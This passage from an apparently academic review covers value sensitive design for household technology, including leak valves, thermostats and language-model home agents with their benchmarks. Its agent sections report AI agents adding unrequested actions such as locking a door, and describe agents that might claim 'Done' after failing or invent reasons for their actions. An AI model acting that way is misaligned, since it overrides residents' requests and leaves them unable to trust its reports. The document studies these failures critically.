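Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) provide a good example of empirical inquiry into the home in *Strangers in the Room*, although they did not go on to design a device. They surveyed 120 owners of smart devices in Britain, 20 each for light bulbs, speakers, security cameras, televisions, kitchen appliances and thermostats. From the answers they identified eight features that made a device seem smart: apps, voice control, an internet connection, remote control, sensing, responsiveness, learning and the delegation of tasks.

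They then interviewed 15 people, using a card for each feature. Participants put the cards next to pictures of devices and said whether adding or removing a card would ease their concerns. They also discussed four imagined homes: one where parents monitored teenagers, one where manufacturers tried to maximise revenue, one where vulnerable people lived with the devices, and one where a landlord or fellow tenant had installed them.

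The cards made people consider what they would give up for a value. When worried about hackers, participants often reached for the "connected" card, then paused because losing the connection would remove much of the device's appeal. Some suggested that devices could communicate only within the home, as a closed-circuit camera does. An engineer could turn that suggestion into a requirement almost directly, but would not know what to build after learning only that people care about privacy.

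Participants were most willing to delegate monitoring. One described door sensors that alerted a friend when her mother, who had early dementia, left her door open at night, so that a neighbour could close it. Participants were more hesitant about delegating tasks such as buying food or sending messages, where a bad choice has consequences. One man would accept simple, well-defined tasks that ran like a direct debit. A leak-detecting valve is hard to classify this way, because closing a pipe is simple but judging whether running water is a leak is not.

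What people accepted also depended on their relationship. One woman thought it was fine to startle her boyfriend by speaking to him through their home camera, but agreed that a landlord who did this to a tenant would violate the tenant's privacy. This supports Friedman's claim about interaction, since the camera's function was the same in both cases.

The study had only 15 interviewees, all independent adults, so it cannot show how common these views are. Seymour and colleagues also acknowledge that participants readily justified monitoring older people without much thought for what those people might want. A designer who relied on these interviews for a care device would therefore learn mainly about the carers' values.

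### From a value to a norm to a requirement

Interviews may establish that tenants value privacy, but privacy is too general for an engineer to test a valve against. Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026), in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, point out that value sensitive design had no concrete procedure for turning values into design requirements until van de Poel introduced the values hierarchy. The hierarchy has general values at the top, norms in the middle, and specific design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a goal, a constraint, or an instruction to do or avoid something.

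*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) describes Van de Poel's example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm based on it is that a hen should have enough living space. That norm leads to requirements an inspector can check with a tape measure: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

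Moving down the hierarchy is called specification, because each step adds detail that fits a particular context. Each element exists "for the sake of" the one above it. In van de Poel's hierarchy for biofuels, one requirement is that the crop should be inedible. This requirement exists for the sake of not raising food prices, which is for the sake of justice to people alive today, which is part of sustainability. The same reasoning is useful for a device that already exists. If a thermostat reports to its maker when residents are at home, the maker should be able to explain what purpose the reporting serves.

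IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* explains that designers translate one level into the next. This translation is not a deduction, so two competent teams can start from the same value and reach different requirements. Existing laws and technical standards also influence the translation, and *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) adds that some values may not be translatable into design characteristics at all.

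Van de Poel therefore asks whether meeting the requirements would count as respecting the value. The hens' 450 cm² is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, so a cage could pass inspection and still fail this test. At the Delft lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his method does not cover it. The same limit applies in the home, where a designer can use a hierarchy to improve a bedroom camera without establishing that anyone should install one.

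A lot can also go wrong before specification begins, when the team decides what a value means, a step van de Poel calls conceptualisation. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven argue that different conceptualisations of a value lead to different requirements. The Delft institute's account uses an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, in which designers protect privacy in a hospital's records by letting only authorised staff see each field. A critic who understands privacy as control over information about oneself would instead give only the patient access by default.

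Van de Poel also suggests using the hierarchy to locate disagreements. Brandon and Ashley both valued thrift but disagreed about whether it required a 42 °C limit on their water heater. Their dispute was about a norm, so a designer who asked only about their values might have concluded that they agreed.

### When requirements conflict

A value tension arises when a design choice that serves one value or person harms another. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such a tension.

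A calculative approach gives each value a weight, scores every option and selects the highest total. In his example, privacy has a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2. Option A scores 5 for privacy and 1 for explainability, so its total is 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17. Option C scores 2 and 5, for a total of 16, so A wins. If both weights were 1, C would win by 7 to 6. The result depends on weights that somebody had to choose, even though the calculation looks objective. Mozer's heating controller depended on a price for discomfort in much the same way.

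In satisficing, designers set a minimum for each value and accept any option that meets them all. This avoids weighting the values, but more than one option may pass, or none. In respecification, designers re-examine the norms, because two values may conflict only under one interpretation. For example, a system may be unable to explain its decisions if privacy means never collecting personal data, but the conflict may disappear if privacy means collecting data only with consent. A team could misuse this method to relax any norm it finds inconvenient. Innovation means looking for a new design that serves both values, which is the most attractive solution when one exists.

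### A record that an auditor can check

A company could go through all these steps in good faith without recording them. In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published a process that requires a record. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) traces the standard to value sensitive design.

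In value-based engineering, the practice built on this standard, a team works through three stages:

1. It describes the planned system, its context, its stakeholders and the outside companies on which it depends.
2. It asks what benefits and harms the system may bring, how it may affect people's character, which moral duties it touches and what matters in the local culture. It groups the answers under values and ranks them.
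3. It derives "ethical value requirements" from the ranked values, then uses a risk analysis to turn these into requirements for the system.

An ethical value requirement can be organisational as well as technical. For example, a company might have to keep a telephone line open at night. The team records its values and requirements in a value register, and senior managers have to take part.

An auditor can trace any requirement, such as a 40-second alarm, back to the value and the stakeholders that justify it. She can also check whether each value has a requirement that serves it, which makes omissions easier to find. But a complete record does not prove that the team consulted the right people or ranked their values well. Austrian Standards has offered a certificate in the method since 2024, but it certifies a person's competence, not the quality of a particular thermostat. Translating abstract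 values into concrete requirements also remains difficult. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies on how to do it.

### A shut-off valve in a rented flat

An invented case shows how these methods work together. Leila rents a second-floor flat with her father, Karim, who has kidney failure and uses a dialysis machine at home. Three times a week, the machine draws about one litre of water a minute for five hours. After a flood elsewhere in the building, the landlord wants to install a valve that shuts off the water when it detects a leak.

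The valve on offer has a flow meter and two rules. It closes if water runs faster than 25 litres a minute for one minute, which suggests a burst hose. It also closes once 250 litres have run without a break, which suggests a forgotten tap or a slower leak. The landlord would control it from his phone.

| Stakeholder | Relation to the valve | What matters to them |
|---|---|---|
| Leila, the tenant | Direct | Running water, privacy, no bill for damage |
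| Karim, who needs water for medical care | Direct | Uninterrupted treatment, keeping his illness private |
| The landlord | Direct | An undamaged building, affordable insurance |
| Grace, who lives downstairs | Indirect | A dry and safe home |
| The insurer | Indirect, unless it receives data | Fewer and smaller claims |

Leak valves may well reduce flood damage, though the evidence is weak and comes mostly from insurance claims. The manufacturer's team starts with property as the value to design for and a scenario in which a hose bursts while everyone is at work. In that scenario, the valve should close as fast as possible, and shutting off the water inconveniences nobody.

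An Envisioning Card about stakeholders prompts the team to ask who could be harmed by a lack of water, and the team arranges to interview people who receive medical care at home. Karim tells the team about his dialysis machine. The engineers calculate that it will have drawn 250 litres after four hours and ten minutes. Because the flow meter cannot distinguish dialysis from a dripping pipe, the valve would shut off the water 50 minutes before the end of every treatment.

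This changes the conceptual work, because safety now has to include protection from losing water as well as from floods. The engineers add a treatment setting, which Karim turns on with a button. While it is on, the controller does not count the first 1.5 litres a minute. His machine can then run for as long as it needs, but the valve still detects larger leaks. The setting turns itself off after six hours so that nobody can leave it on by mistake.

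The team also learns from the interviews that Karim is attached to the machine during treatment and cannot walk to the valve under the kitchen sink, so he needs a second button beside his chair. The landlord says he wants to see daily water use to check whether Leila is subletting. By van de Poel's test, the team can treat this as a preference that they have no reason to build into the valve.

| Matter | Norm | Requirement | Test |
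|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | Stop a serious leak before it does much damage below | Outside treatment, close after one minute above 25 litres a minute, or after 250 litres without a break | With a flow of 30 litres a minute, no more than 35 litres pass before the valve has shut |
| Warning | Let residents correct the valve whenever waiting does little harm | At 200 litres, sound an alarm, flash a light and state the reason | Nine in ten test users, including deaf users, can say what is about to happen and why |
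| Manual reopening | Residents decide whether they have water | A lever works without power, a phone or an account, and a battery-powered button works from a chair; the landlord cannot open or close the valve | With the power and internet off, nine in ten users, including people with a weak grip, restore the water within a minute |
| Data access | Nobody outside the flat learns how its residents live | The landlord learns only that the valve has closed or reopened; the insurer receives nothing unless Leila sends it | A tester using the landlord's account cannot obtain water use or the treatment setting |
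| Logs | Someone can explain every closure afterwards | Record the time, flow, rule, software version and any changed limit; store this in the valve for 90 days | An outside engineer correctly explains 20 staged closures from the log alone |

Each requirement serves a norm, and each norm serves a value. The lever, for example, serves the norm that residents decide about their water, and that norm serves their autonomy and, in Karim's case, his health. The figures in the requirements are less certain than these links. The 250-litre limit allows a full bath but would interrupt a 25-minute shower at 10 litres a minute, so the team would need to test it in real homes before release.

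### A burst hose during treatment

The treatment setting removes the conflict over ordinary dialysis, but a washing-machine hose could still burst while Karim is attached to his dialysis machine. Closing the valve at once would cut off his water supply mid-treatment, but waiting five minutes so that he can end the treatment safely may let another 150 litres run towards Grace's ceiling.

The value dams and flows method does not help here. Karim strongly objects to immediate closure and Grace strongly objects to any delay, so both options are dams and the team has no option left. A calculation would require the team to put a price on an interrupted treatment and a ruined ceiling, and the prices it chose would decide the result.

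Innovation comes closest to a solution. A plumber could connect the dialysis machine upstream of the valve, so that the valve could shut off water to the rest of the flat immediately. But the landlord might refuse to pay for it, and a manufacturer that sells the same valve for thousands of flats cannot assume that every flat has this connection. Stopping a leak in the machine's hose would also require a separate valve.

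The team could instead respecify Karim's norm. He may not need every treatment to run uninterrupted, as long as he never loses water before he can stop safely. If his kidney nurse confirms that five minutes is enough, a five-minute delay with a loud alarm meets this norm, and he can end the delay early by pressing his button. Changes outside the device can help too. The insurer could agree in writing to cover damage caused by the delay, and Grace could have a number to call at any hour.

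The delay is probably justified, because an interrupted treatment could seriously harm Karim, whereas a ceiling can usually be repaired. Treatments take only 15 of the 168 hours in a week, so if hoses burst equally often at all hours, about one burst in eleven would happen during a treatment. This judgment would change if the water could reach Grace's electrical wiring.

The delay still makes Grace take on extra risk for someone else's health, against her wishes. The manufacturer cannot tell her why her ceiling has less protection three evenings a week without revealing that somebody upstairs is ill. Karim may choose to tell her, but a design that depended on this would require him to give up his privacy to stay safe. The landlord's messages could also reveal the treatment, so they should give only the time the valve closed. A record of when the leak began would show the five-minute delay.

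### Checking the valve against the two conditions

To test tracking, the engineers can change one fact at a time. They run water at one litre a minute for five hours, first with the treatment setting on and then with it off. The valve stays open in the first test and closes after 250 litres in the second, so it responds to Karim's reason only if he remembers to press the button. If he forgets, the alarm at 200 litres gives him 50 minutes to press it before the valve closes.

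They then run 30 litres a minute into a drain in one test and across the floor in another. The valve closes both times because it measures only the flow, not where the water goes. The valve resembles the classifier that recognised snow instead of wolves, but its mistake is usually harmless and a resident can reverse it with the lever. A moisture sensor on the floor would improve the tracking.

Software that learned the household's normal water use would need further checks. It might learn that long, slow flows are normal on dialysis days, which would help Karim, but it might also learn to treat a slow leak as normal. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that learning systems can lose the values their designers built in, and recommend monitoring them for as long as they are in use. The team could let the software lower the valve's two limits but never raise them.

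For the tracing condition, the team has to identify someone who can answer for the valve. The landlord is a poor candidate because the privacy requirement keeps him from knowing about the treatments. The engineer who approved the five-minute delay is a better one, if she understands what it means for a dialysis patient and for the flat below. The value register can show her name beside that decision, but this doesn't prove that she understood it. If she leaves the company, her successor has to learn why the delay exists before an update changes it.

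When Leila and Karim move out, the next tenant may also depend on water for medical care but not know about the treatment setting. The landlord can give every new tenant a page of instructions without asking about anyone's health, and the manufacturer can print those instructions on the valve in case he forgets.

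## Which features let people understand, correct and stop a home system?

The valve in Leila's flat gives a warning and a reason before it closes, can be reopened with a lever, and keeps a log. Designers can give a thermostat or a home agent similar features. Each feature also places some burden on the household, often by requiring attention. A feature that works for a valve with two rules may not work for an agent built on a language model.

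### What people expect of a home that acts by itself

In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) showed 32 people slides about Donald, a fictional man whose home runs itself. In the cheerful version, the home regulates its own temperature and restocks the fridge. In the grim version, windows open for no apparent reason, lights go out while Donald is using them, and the system sends his car for recycling to reduce his carbon footprint. The method comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who upset everyday expectations so that people would put them into words.

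At first the participants liked the idea and dismissed Donald's troubles as faults that engineers would fix. They began to object when they imagined such a system in their own homes. They wanted to know what it was doing, why, and on whose behalf. One asked whether the advice to replace the car came from a company that wanted to sell cars. They had little interest in how the software worked internally. When one participant said that few people know what goes on in a gas boiler, another replied that people do understand the thermostat.

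They also wanted this explanation before or during the action, not after the car had gone. Some actions, such as opening a window while nobody is home, could be unwelcome even when well explained. The timing of questions mattered too, and one man said he would be angry if the house asked him about carrots as he came in with 15 shopping bags.

The participants were 20 staff members at the researchers' university and 12 visitors to a technology festival, and many worked in design, computing or research. Each workshop lasted about 75 minutes, and the participants never lived with such a home. The workshops are useful for finding out what people might object to, but they don't show which features a household would still use after a year.

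### Explaining what happened and what did not

Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards had similarly argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that a system acting on guesses about people's circumstances should show them what information it has, how it got it and what it is doing in response. They doubted that software could reliably infer people's intentions from sensors, so they thought people would need to see this in order to step in.

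Following their principle, Irene's learning thermostat might display the message "No movement in the living room since 20:00, so heating reduced to 14 °C until morning." She could see at once that it had treated an empty room as an empty house. A green leaf or the words "eco mode" would show her that something had changed but not what was wrong.

For *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of how a system behaved, gave them various kinds of automatic explanation, and tested their understanding. People who were told why the system had acted understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it had not acted in some other way understood it less well, but could still perform adequately.

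This suggests showing the "why" by default. Residents still need to be able to ask "why not", since they will often want to know why a room is cold. A thermostat could then show that the heating is off because a sensor has detected an open window. These explanations should appear only on request, because at any moment there are countless things a home system is not doing. The experiment was also much simpler than daily life, as participants studied one system briefly and did not rely on it to heat their homes through a winter.

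An explanation is of limited use if people can't act on it. *A Design Philosophy for Agents in the Smart Home* (Seymour, 2020) describes a six-week trial in which three households used Aretha, a prototype that showed them which companies their devices were sending data to and taught them about privacy. The households first asked where the data went, and then why the companies needed it. Towards the end, they could use a firewall to block traffic between a device and a company, but it did not meet their needs, and they looked for their own controls. Three households are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that designers should test an explanation and its matching control together.

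### Previews and confirmations

A preview shows what a system is about to do. It is particularly useful for automations, because briefly checking a rule beforehand can prevent months of mistakes. When Irene asked her agent to keep her bills down, it could have shown her the calendar rule before creating it. It could also have applied the rule to the previous month and listed the evenings when the rule would have cooled the house while she was home.

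*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, a home agent that has the user review its whole plan once, and lets them change it, before anything runs. Given the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep", IoTGPT first lists subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the light. It then turns them into device commands and fills in the settings from the user's stored preferences. Where it has no evidence of a preference, it chooses a cautious setting and flags it.

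The review matters because the agent sometimes does more than the user asked. Yu and colleagues tested it on 97 instructions with several language models and found unrequested commands in 8% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When told to save energy when nobody was home, the agent also locked the door. They consider many of these additions potentially useful, but locking the door could shut out a child who comes home without a key. They also report that some more capable models scored lower because they added more steps. If that pattern holds, the review will become more necessary as models improve.

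A confirmation goes further than a preview because the system waits for approval before acting. Bellotti and Edwards proposed that a system should act and make correction easy when there is slight doubt about what the user wants, ask for confirmation when the doubt is serious, and offer a choice when there is no real basis for a guess.

Even a small chance of a serious mistake can justify a question. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of misunderstanding a request, and a mistake would cause the resident an hour of trouble. Asking saves her an average of 72 seconds (2% of an hour), so it is worthwhile if answering takes 12 seconds. If the mistake only affected a lamp that she could switch back in half a minute, asking would save an average of 0.6 seconds, which is less than the time she would spend answering.

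This calculation assumes that she reads the question. If the agent asks her to confirm 50 things a day and 49 of them are right, she will probably start approving them all by reflex, which is known as confirmation fatigue. If she reads only one question in ten, the average saving from asking falls to 0.12 minutes, less than the 0.2 minutes each question takes if she still pauses over it. The unnecessary questions about lamps then make the important one about heating useless too. An agent should therefore ask for confirmation only when an act is hard to reverse or could harm someone, and word the question so that the unusual part stands out.

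### Overrides, undo and logs

An override is easier to use if it shows when it will end. The Nest owner who turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter could not tell the thermostat that the change was for her visit. A thermostat could offer the options "until tonight", "until I change it" and "every week", and show whether it will learn from the choice. One design in the British trial of price-responsive thermostats held a requested temperature for an hour, then returned to its learned settings.

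Setting a duration takes an extra press, so many people will accept the one the device suggests. An hour of extra heat suits someone who has just come in from the cold, but it could leave a feverish person in a cooling bedroom at midnight. The safer default is to keep extra heat on until morning and end a very low setting sooner.

Undo is most useful when one command has changed several devices. If "movie night" closes the blinds, dims six lights and lowers the heating, a resident shouldn't have to reverse each change separately. Undo should also remove anything the software learned from the mistake, or the system may repeat it.

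However, undoing a command does not always undo its effects. A thermostat setting can return to 21 °C immediately, but the house takes much longer to warm up. Water can't be taken back from a lawn, and Mary still has to return or use the extra broccoli. Designers can rely on undo for lights and music, but not for purchases, unlocked doors or a long period without heat.

An activity log lets someone reconstruct a failure later, which helps meet the tracing condition. Besides the change itself, such as "Heating set to 14 °C at 20:00", the log should record the rule or request behind it, the sensor readings used, and which person or company created the rule. The main drawback is reduced privacy, especially for someone in an abusive relationship.

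### Switches that work without the network

In a study by Nilsson and colleagues, one participant called the off button the most important thing on a machine. He imagined a car that refuses to start because its driver has been drinking, even though someone who is bleeding to death needs to get to a hospital. Another replied that nobody wants a car to switch off at 70 miles an hour. A third described a "sliding scale" of how smart the car should be.

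At home, too, "off" can mean several things. Switching off a heating system completely in January could let the pipes freeze. A better off switch would stop the schedules, the learning and all remote commands, and leave a plain thermostat holding a safe temperature. A resident could then stop the automation without first working out which part had failed.

Physical controls also serve people without an account, like the visiting grandmother in Taiwan who used only the wall switch. These controls add to the price of a device and help only those who can reach and operate them. Children can press them too, so some need a guard or a safe range. The software must also detect manual changes, so that a schedule still works after a visitor has used the switch.

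If these controls run locally, they keep working when a company's servers fail, unlike those of the overheated beds. Running locally is easy for a thermostat, which needs no internet connection to compare two temperatures, but harder for a home agent. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) recommend running the language model at home so that the agent does not depend on the internet, but their own machine ran into memory problems and they used an online service instead. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, scored 34% on requests involving several devices, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 87%. For reliable control, heating, water and locks should therefore work without the agent.

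### Ten levels, or two dimensions?

These features raise an older question about how much of a task to automate. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automated work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The researchers described ten levels of automation for choosing and carrying out actions, from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it does everything and ignores the person.

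All of Irene's thermostats act by signalling the boiler. The manual thermostat automates little else except measuring the temperature. The learning thermostat also detects movement, infers whether anyone is home and chooses a setpoint. The home agent also gathers and interprets information from speech and a calendar. On the night Irene was ill, the learning thermostat had too little information, while the agent had the right information but did not use it. An engineer could not work out which function failed just from knowing that one system was "more automated" than another.

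Levels 5 to 7 are the most relevant to that night. Suppose the system is about to lower the heating at eight o'clock, but Irene is already asleep.

| Level | What the system does | What happens if Irene doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proposes 14 °C and waits for her approval | The house stays warm |
| 6 | Announces 14 °C and gives her ten minutes to object | The house cools |
| 7 | Sets 14 °C, then tells her | The house cools |

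Level 5 is safest for Irene but a bad choice for a leak valve, because nobody may be home to approve the closure while the kitchen floods. A valve should normally work at level 7, and Karim's dialysis setting delays the closure, which moves the valve to about level 6. In both cases, the designer needs to know what will happen if nobody answers. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend first considering the effects on people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of errors.

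The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a design can have a lot of both human control and computer automation. He puts the two on separate axes instead of treating human control as whatever remains after automation. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still chooses the subject and the moment, and can change the settings.

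Engineers can also give a resident more control over a thermostat without giving them more of the work. They can add a minimum temperature, a clear reason for each change and an override with a stated duration, while the software still predicts, plans and runs the boiler as before. This fits Umbrello's claim that an automatic thermostat can be under more meaningful control than a manual one. It is also a reason not to treat the ten levels as a single scale from human to machine control.

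A designer who uses Shneiderman's two axes still faces the choice in the table. At eight o'clock, for example, the thermostat must either wait for Irene's answer or act without it. His argument is strongest for a whole system over months, while the ten levels remain useful for a single decision. The older model is also less one-dimensional than the slider suggests, because a designer can fully automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person.

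Adjustable autonomy lets residents choose how much the system does without asking them. Grouping actions by their consequences is a reasonable compromise between one setting for the whole home and a separate setting for every device. Lights and music could form one group, heating and water another, and locks and spending a third. A single setting wouldn't suit a family that may want the lights to run automatically but approve every purchase, and setting each device separately would bring back the chores that automation was meant to remove. In many homes the person who installed the system would choose these settings, so other residents need to be able to see and question them.

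### Can a home agent tell when to ask?

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test that the appliance maker Midea developed with several universities, helps show whether language models act when they should ask. It contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. Some are plain commands, such as setting a water heater to 45 °C. Others require the model to answer questions about the home, control several devices, use remembered preferences, follow a conversation or create an automation. In 150 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous, for example "The room is too dark."

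The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In one, the model received a full description of the home and had to answer without looking anything up. In the other, it received only a list of rooms and devices and had to use tools to check their states and operate them. Software then compared the state of the home with the intended result. A model failed if it changed a device that the task did not involve, which makes the test stricter about unwanted actions than many people would be.

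Another language model, GPT-5, judged the clarifying questions. A good question had to ask for important missing information. A question failed if its answer was already known, if the request was clear enough to carry out, or if it was as vague as "What do you want to do?" Human experts checked 200 of GPT-5's judgements of questions and other answers, and agreed with 98% of them.

| Model | All tasks, with tools | Ambiguous requests, without tools | Ambiguous requests, with tools | Automations, with tools |
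|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 72.7% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 61.3% | 91.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.6% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.5% | 65.3% | 85.3% | 64.0% |

All four models handled ambiguous requests better when they could inspect the home. An agent that can check which lights are already on has less need to ask the user. Newer models may score higher, but they will probably still benefit from checking the home before asking.

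Without tools, the models also differed in how readily they asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted when it should have asked 46 times, and asked when it should have acted 14 times. The second error was more common for GPT-5.4 (60 times, against 25 for the first) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (85 against 26). Needless questions were therefore DeepSeek's main problem, although *SMH-Bench* attributes mistakes about whether to ask or act to models acting on too little information. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the two errors almost equally often, acting too soon 32 times and asking needlessly 33 times.

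A single accuracy score counts needless questions and wrong actions as equal errors, but they affect a resident differently. A needless question takes a few seconds to answer and adds to confirmation fatigue. A wrong action may go unnoticed until the house is cold. A household might therefore prefer too many questions about heating and too few about lamps. A designer could get both from one model by giving it different instructions for each.

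Automations were the hardest category for most models. Qwen3.5-397B had the best score with tools, at 69.3%. In the largest simulated home, with 135 devices, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with 56.7% of automations and GPT-5.4 with 36.7%. This is worrying now that Google lets outside agents create automations, and it gives residents more reason to insist on a preview for automations than for any other kind of task.

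Many failures left the home unchanged. In one case, a model found the right water heater but omitted two required settings, so the simulator rejected the command. In another, the user wanted lights to come on when sensors detected someone on the stairs. The model inspected the sensors but never created the rule. Instead, it asked the user to confirm a detail about the sensors, a step that should have protected the user's control.

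### Remembering what residents want

An agent that remembers preferences can ask fewer questions, but it can also apply an old preference at the wrong time. *Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Midea, tested this with 389 cases based on real users' records. In each case, a model had to change its memory, use it to interpret a request, or leave it alone.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 78.7% correct, followed by GPT-5 (73.3%) and Qwen3-235B (68.1%). Fifty-three cases should not have involved memory, and some of these tested whether the model would avoid storing what it was told. Gemini and GPT-5 each got 14 of the 53 wrong. If a model wrongly stores a preference, a resident may not discover the mistake for weeks, until the preference affects a later request.

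Guo and colleagues also trained small models with a strict reward. A checking program gives a score of 1 or 0 on each of three points: whether the device, room and settings are right, whether the output has the same structure as the request, and whether the model has avoided improper use of memory. The training method multiplies the scores:

r = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

If the model chooses the bedroom air conditioner instead of the one in the living room, its score is 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. Adding the three values would have given it two points out of three, even though it cooled the wrong room. The second check distinguishes a single action ("start the washing machine and set it to 40 °C") from a standing rule ("whenever the washing machine starts, set it to 40 °C"), because confusing the two would have lasting effects.

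The complete reward also includes a smaller term for the model's confidence in choosing the right kind of memory action, and is zero if the model chooses the wrong kind. Adding the three scores instead of multiplying them lowered the accuracy of a model with four billion parameters from 62.0% to 57.3%. A model with eight billion parameters reached 74.0% with the strict reward, compared with 58.6% for the same model with Mem0, an existing memory system.

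A second test used longer histories, averaging 11 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.3% and GPT-5 scored 64.2%. Guo and colleagues report 78.0% for their own eight-billion-parameter model in the text but 53.3% in the results table. The lower figure is more plausible because the other models also did worse on this test than on the first.

In a month-long trial with real users of a home assistant, the method raised the task completion rate by 1.34%. This is some evidence of practical value, but it doesn't show whether people knew what the assistant had stored about them. The system can delete a memory when a user asks, but this helps only users who know the memory exists. A home agent should therefore let each resident see their stored preferences, where each one came from and when it was last used.

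### When something breaks

An agent that handles ordinary requests well may still handle emergencies badly. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested agents on both using Home Assistant, the open-source home platform. On 250 requests that mixed possible and impossible commands for several devices, Grok 4.1 with optimised instructions had the best result, 89.9%. They also tested agents on 25 failures, drawn from a set that included power cuts, conflicting sensor readings, cloud outages and threats to life. Grok 4.1 again had the best result, but it was 48.6%.

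These percentages are F1 scores, which combine precision, P (the share of the agent's commands that were correct), with recall, R (the share of the necessary commands that it gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a burst pipe requires four commands, and the agent gives three, two of them correct. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 score is 57%. The score is the same whether the agent failed to send a notification or failed to close the valve. A score of 48.6% therefore does not mean the agent handled about half of the failures safely.

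The figures in Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez do not establish their conclusion that agents which reason and act in several steps cope better with failures than models that answer once. With only 25 cases, the best score has a margin of error of plus or minus ten percentage points, and Grok 4.1 scored 47.0% without the extra steps. The finding that scores were low is better supported, since no model did well with any method.

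Their safeguards are a more useful result. The agent needed a temporary access token that a user could revoke at any time, and the researchers gave it no tools for changing the operating system or the network. When they asked it for restricted information, it tried the tools it had and failed to get it. Such limits work even if the model misunderstands its instructions or is misled by text from outside the home, such as a message or a web page.

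### What the scores leave out

A high score on these tests would not show that residents have control. Each task in *SMH-Bench* has a correct answer that the researchers fixed in advance, and GPT-5 both wrote the requests and judged some of the replies. Real residents change their minds, disagree with each other, and sometimes learn what they want only after seeing what the system has done.

The simulator also checks the final state of the devices, but for commands it does not check whether the agent described that state truthfully. An agent that admits it failed to start the water heater gets the same score as one that fails and says "Done", although only the first reply prompts the user to start the heater themselves.

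Yu and colleagues asked 15 people aged 24 to 32 to rate how well different agents adjusted devices to a user's preferences. IoTGPT averaged 6.0 out of 7, against 3.0 for the better of two earlier agents. But the preferences came from activity records generated by a language model, so participants were judging how well an agent suited a fictional person. The ratings do not show whether they would have accepted its choices in their own homes.

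Confident explanations can make errors harder to notice. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested a home energy agent on 120 questions and requests, using data from four real homes. The agent was right in 86% of device-control tasks but only 49% of cost estimates. A resident who has seen it operate the lights correctly all week has little reason to doubt its claim that a colder bedroom will save her €20 a month.

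When someone asks an agent why it lowered the heating, a language model can produce a plausible reason unrelated to the actual cause. Lim and colleagues found that explanations increase trust, which is helpful only if the explanations are true. It is safer to take the facts from the log, including the rule, the sensor reading and the time, and use the model only to put them into plain words. If the log contains no cause, the agent should report that the cause is unknown.

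A better test of control would put residents in a working home and introduce a harmless fault, such as an automation that lowers the heating on the wrong evening. Researchers could measure how long people take to notice the fault, whether they can identify its cause, and how many correct it without help. They should include residents who did not install the system, and repeat the test after several months, when the household has stopped reading every message.

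## Has value sensitive design worked for household technology?

A trial with a planted fault and a long follow-up would also be a good test of value sensitive design, but few household projects have run one. Each project needs checking for whether it identified a value, changed a design and left residents better off. Many projects identify values without changing a design, and a changed design may help nobody. Suppose a team interviews tenants, learns that they value privacy, and removes the microphone from a thermostat. The team has identified a value and changed a design, but the tenants are better off only if less information about them leaves the flat and they haven't lost something they needed more, such as a way to call for help.

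### Photographs, cartoons and a building standard

In *Probing user values in the home environment*, Haines, Mitchell and colleagues describe a study of what people valued, which they carried out for two British projects that were building prototype smart home systems. They used cultural probes, which are materials that researchers give people to record their own lives. The technique comes from outside value sensitive design. Eight people each received a digital camera and seven sealed envelopes, each containing a task, such as photographing the five things they valued most about their home.

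Only 7 of the 40 photographs of valued things showed technology. Most of the others showed home comforts, family, gardens and living space. But technology appeared in 33 of the 39 photographs of things that saved time, so the participants appreciated machines for chores but didn't treasure them. They also left notes where someone would see them, such as by the kettle or on the stairs, so the researchers warned against a single central display.

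These findings had little effect on the products, because the companies had decided what to build before the study began. Haines and colleagues did make sure the devices had consistent layouts and menus, but they were unsure whether the photographs had given the engineers much insight. They suggested that engineers help sort the photographs next time, instead of receiving the results.

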